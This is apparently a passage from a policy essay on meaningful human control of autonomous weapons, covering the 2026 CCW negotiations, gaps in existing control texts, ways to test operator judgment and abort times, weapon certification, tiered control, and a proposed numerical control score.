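A group of government experts under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons has been drafting possible rules. Their draft, the CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), would prohibit states from acquiring autonomous weapons that they cannot use lawfully, except in small numbers for training and for developing countermeasures. It also calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report* records that the chair moved this phrase from the part on existing law to the part on obligations specific to autonomous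 weapons. The move would make it easier to read control as a separate duty, which is what the maximalists want.

Some governments reject that reading. The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, its chair told a United Nations (2026) meeting. In another United Nations transcript, Türkiye says it understands that the report's references to control create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control of a weapon.

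### The Geneva conference of November 2026

The Convention's member states met in Geneva that November to decide what to do with the experts' work. A clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. Campaigners counted 98 states that supported or were open to a binding agreement, according to JURIST. But the Convention decides by consensus, so any one of its 128 members can block a decision.

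*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the wording changed during the last night. At about two in the morning, the text on the screen read "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and "prohibitions and restrictions" had been removed. States then agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

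The expert group will draft this instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide afterwards whether it is binding. The Swiss ambassador who presided called the result a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate, and Løvold, who favours a treaty, thinks supporters will have to pursue one elsewhere. That may be right, since Russia and the United States can each veto a binding text in 2028, just as they could in 2026. Until then, any test of control will have to come from national governments and their armies.

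### What the texts leave out

The table compares what the four most specific texts offer the operator under each of the four conditions of control.

| Text | Information | Time | Means to intervene | Authority to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US directive | Clear display of the system's status, training in its limits | Limits on how long an attack may last, no minimum for the operator | Procedures to switch functions off | Not mentioned |
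| Senate draft | Adequate monitoring data | Not mentioned | Ways to intervene or end an attack | "Ultimate human responsibility", but no protection for refusing |
| 2023 declaration | Training against automation bias | Not mentioned | Ability to disengage or deactivate | Not mentioned |
| ICRC position | Predictable effects, human supervision | Intervention must be timely | Ability to deactivate | Not mentioned |

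The British and UN phrases could cover all four conditions or none, depending on who interprets the context.

Nearly every text requires an off switch, perhaps because engineers can build one and inspectors can see it. The time needed to use the switch receives much less attention, although the switch is useless without it. Soldiers must already refuse clearly unlawful orders, but that duty gives little authority to an officer who merely doubts a target and wants another hour to check.

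### Planting mistakes in an exercise

The American directive contains one requirement that could be the basis for a test. AGORA's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* reproduces the review procedure, which requires senior officials to verify, before a weapon enters service, that its interfaces, doctrine and training "have been demonstrated to allow" appropriate human judgment. The directive does not define a successful demonstration, but several measurements could be used to define one.

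The most informative test would mix deliberately wrong recommendations with right ones in an exercise, without telling the operators which are which. Testers would measure how well the operators tell them apart by counting how many of each they reject. If testers counted only the mistakes caught, a unit could score well by rejecting half of all recommendations, whether right or wrong.

Measuring how often a unit rejects wrong recommendations requires many of them. If a unit rejects 15 of 25, its true rate could plausibly be from 41% to 77%. If it rejects 60 of 100, the range narrows to between 50% and 69%. At 40 recommendations an hour with one in a hundred wrong, operators would need 250 hours to see 100 wrong ones. Testers could make one in ten wrong and finish in 25 hours, but operators who keep finding mistakes will probably be more alert than on a normal shift. It would be better to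 divide the 250 hours among 25 operators, although the result would then describe the unit and not any one operator.

A unit that writes its own test can plant easy mistakes, such as a tractor labelled as a tank. Outsiders should choose the mistakes instead, and draw on real failures, like a friendly aircraft that the software displays as a missile. They also need an independent source for the right answers. If testers had relied on the database that listed the school in Minab as a Revolutionary Guard facility, they would have marked an officer wrong for refusing that target. Even with these safeguards, the test can contain only the kinds of mistake somebody has thought of.

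Records of real attacks cannot replace the exercise. Suppose a unit approves 900 of 1,000 recommendations, and investigators later find that 30 of the 900 were wrong. Nobody investigates the 100 targets that the unit refused. If 3 of those were wrong, the reviewers rejected 9% of the wrong recommendations and 10% of the right ones, so they did no better than if they had refused targets at random. If 60 were wrong, they rejected 67% of the wrong recommendations and only 4% of the right ones. The unit's records would look the same in both cases. A commander could require reviewers to refuse at least 10% of targets, but that might not improve their choice of which ones to refuse.

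### Decision times and questions

Operators who really examine targets should take longer over difficult ones. To test this, specialists who are not taking part rate the difficulty of each case beforehand, and the software records how long each decision takes. An operator who spends 20 seconds each on a lone tank in a field and an office building in a town is probably not checking the building.

Review time is weak evidence by itself, though. An experienced reviewer may spot a decisive clue at once, and a slow one may have been doing something else. Some of the most dangerous cases, such as a consistent but outdated record, look easy, so a quick decision on them would seem normal. Review time is also the easiest measure to game, since a reviewer can leave a case on the screen for two minutes before clicking "approve". It is more useful for choosing which units to examine further than for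 certifying any of them.

Testers can also pause an exercise without warning, blank the screens and ask the operator questions such as what the newest evidence is that a building is a command post, who else might be inside, and what the weapon will do if the link fails. Before the Vincennes fired, the useful question would have been whether the aircraft was climbing. Before the second Patriot shoot-down, it would have been what happens when a launcher becomes ready.

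Crews can memorise answers to questions they expect, but altered cases are harder to prepare for. A tester could remove the tube from the truck's roof, ask whether the software would still classify the truck as a launcher, and then run the software to check the answer. A person can answer every question correctly and still approve a bad target because the queue is long or the commander is impatient, so testers also need to plant mistakes.

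### Stopping an attack at full workload

To measure abort time, testers change the situation during a simulated attack. For example, a family climbs into the targeted truck at a moment the operator cannot predict, while other recommendations keep arriving at the usual rate. Testers measure the time from when the family becomes visible to when the weapon turns away. Starting the clock when the operator presses the abort button would leave out the time spent noticing, understanding and deciding, which usually take the longest.

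The average stopping time can be short enough even when some stops come too late. Suppose the last abort point comes 12 seconds after the family appears, and half of the stops succeed within 9 seconds but only 70% within 12. Three attacks in ten would then hit the family, even though the median stopping time is only 9 seconds. Testers should therefore report the share of stops that succeed in time, along with the number of valid attacks that operators stop by mistake.

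An army can improve its test results by using rested crews, a short queue of targets and a perfect radio link. Even an honest exercise leaves out some of the fear and fatigue of war. Stopping an attack may also be easier than in war, because nobody gives up a real chance to hit an enemy. Repeating the test at the end of a long shift, with some of the links jammed, would remove some of these advantages.

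These measurements would not show whether an operator is free to refuse a target. An exercise could test that by having a senior officer press the operator to approve a planted mistake. Inspectors could also check what happened to people who refused targets in the past year, how much paperwork each refusal took, and how often superiors overruled refusals.

An independent body has to run these tests, and in the United States the natural candidate is the Pentagon's office for operational testing. The Senate draft would have the office check that autonomous weapons work in realistic conditions. But the Arms Control Association reports that the Pentagon's budget request for this year would cut the office's funding by two-thirds.

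### Certifying the machine instead

M. L. Cummings, the former fighter pilot whose drone simulation measured how slowly operators notice trouble, thinks the goal should be "meaningful human certification" rather than live control. The 2019 essay *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* describes this as people rigorously testing a weapon before it is used, to establish that it performs well enough. An operator who has one second to judge a missile's target adds little, so it may be safer to demand better proof from the engineers that the weapon works.

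Proof of this kind requires a great deal of testing. If a weapon attacks the wrong target once in every 1,000 encounters, it still has about a 5% chance of getting through 3,000 encounters without a mistake:

*(1 − 0.001)³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05*

Testers therefore need about 3,000 flawless trials to be 95% confident that the error rate is below one in 1,000. Showing that a successor to Patriot would improve on its 2003 record, about one friendly flight shot down in every 20,000, would take about 60,000 flawless trials, all in conditions resembling the next war. Shaya's vehicle classifier did far worse in new scenes than in familiar ones, so certification in one place may provide little assurance in another. New software can also invalidate the certification, and the American directive already requires retesting after changes.

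Certification seems strongest for weapons that do one narrow task in a place the testers can reproduce, such as a gun that shoots down missiles far out at sea. It is weakest where civilians and fighters mix. It also does not help when a target changes after launch, when the law still requires the attacker to cancel the attack if possible. An army can require both a certificate and a working abort command.

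### Different control for different weapons

The lawyer Daniele Amoroso and the philosopher Guglielmo Tamburrini would vary the level of control with the weapon and its use. They say human control has three purposes: to prevent harm when the machine fails, to ensure that somebody is accountable, and to keep moral decisions about life and death with people. "If-then" rules would link the features of a mission to a level on their version of Sharkey's scale. A person would normally have to choose the target, and a lower level would be acceptable only if states had agreed on an exception. For example, supervision with a veto might be enough for a purely defensive weapon that fires at incoming missiles.

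This avoids requiring the same level of control from a missile-defence crew as from a planner who has a day to decide. The American directive similarly exempts some defensive weapons from senior review, but Amoroso and Tamburrini start from a high level of control and require a reason to lower it.

The exceptions are hard to describe. Patriot was defending against missiles when it killed friendly aircrew in 2003. A rule based only on the type of weapon would have allowed its operators to have only a veto. A better rule would also consider what else is in the sky, and require the operators' consent when friendly aircraft greatly outnumber enemy missiles. Commanders would then have to change the level of control as the battle changed. Where operators had only a veto, they could still have too little time to use it unless the rule set a minimum.

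### Turning control into a score

Nayak, Malik and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms*, propose a number. Their subject is software that states use to attack computer networks, but the method could be applied to other weapons. Raters score a weapon from 0 to 1 on five points: how well the state understands it, can predict its targets, can override it, has time to intervene, and can audit its decisions afterwards. A weapon with no abort path scores 0 for override, and one that a designated operator can always stop scores 1. The total is a weighted sum:

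*control = 0.25 × understanding + 0.25 × prediction + 0.30 × override + 0.10 × time + 0.10 × audit*

The passing mark rises with *π*, the chance that the most civilian-looking of the possible targets really is civilian. It also depends on *R*, the lowest acceptable ratio of military advantage to harm:

*passing mark = 0.70 × π + 0.30 × (1 − 1/R)*

With *R* set at 15 and *π* at 85%, the passing mark is 0.875. Nayak and colleagues scored eleven known cyber operations between 0.19 and 0.66, so all of them failed. A hypothetical, well-governed defensive system scored 0.91 and passed.

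They acknowledge that the weight for override is a "design choice", that no court has adopted the ratio of 15, and that they have designed but not held an expert panel to set the weights. The failures don't depend much on those choices, since every operation still fails if any one of the five points is dropped. The imaginary system's pass is fragile, because three copies of a language model that scored the same cases independently gave it between 0.80 and 0.82, below the passing mark.

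Adding up the scores also lets a high score on one point hide a low score on another. In Nayak and colleagues' own example, a system with full marks on everything except override, where it gets 0.60, totals 0.88 and passes, although their standard for override is about 0.93. They therefore want raters to check each point separately as well. Even a missile whose crew learns of a mistake only at the moment of impact, and so scores 0 for time, totals 0.90 and passes if it has full marks elsewhere, although the crew has no chance to press the abort button. Judging a weapon by its lowest score would catch this and would need no weights, though somebody would still have to choose the passing mark for each point.
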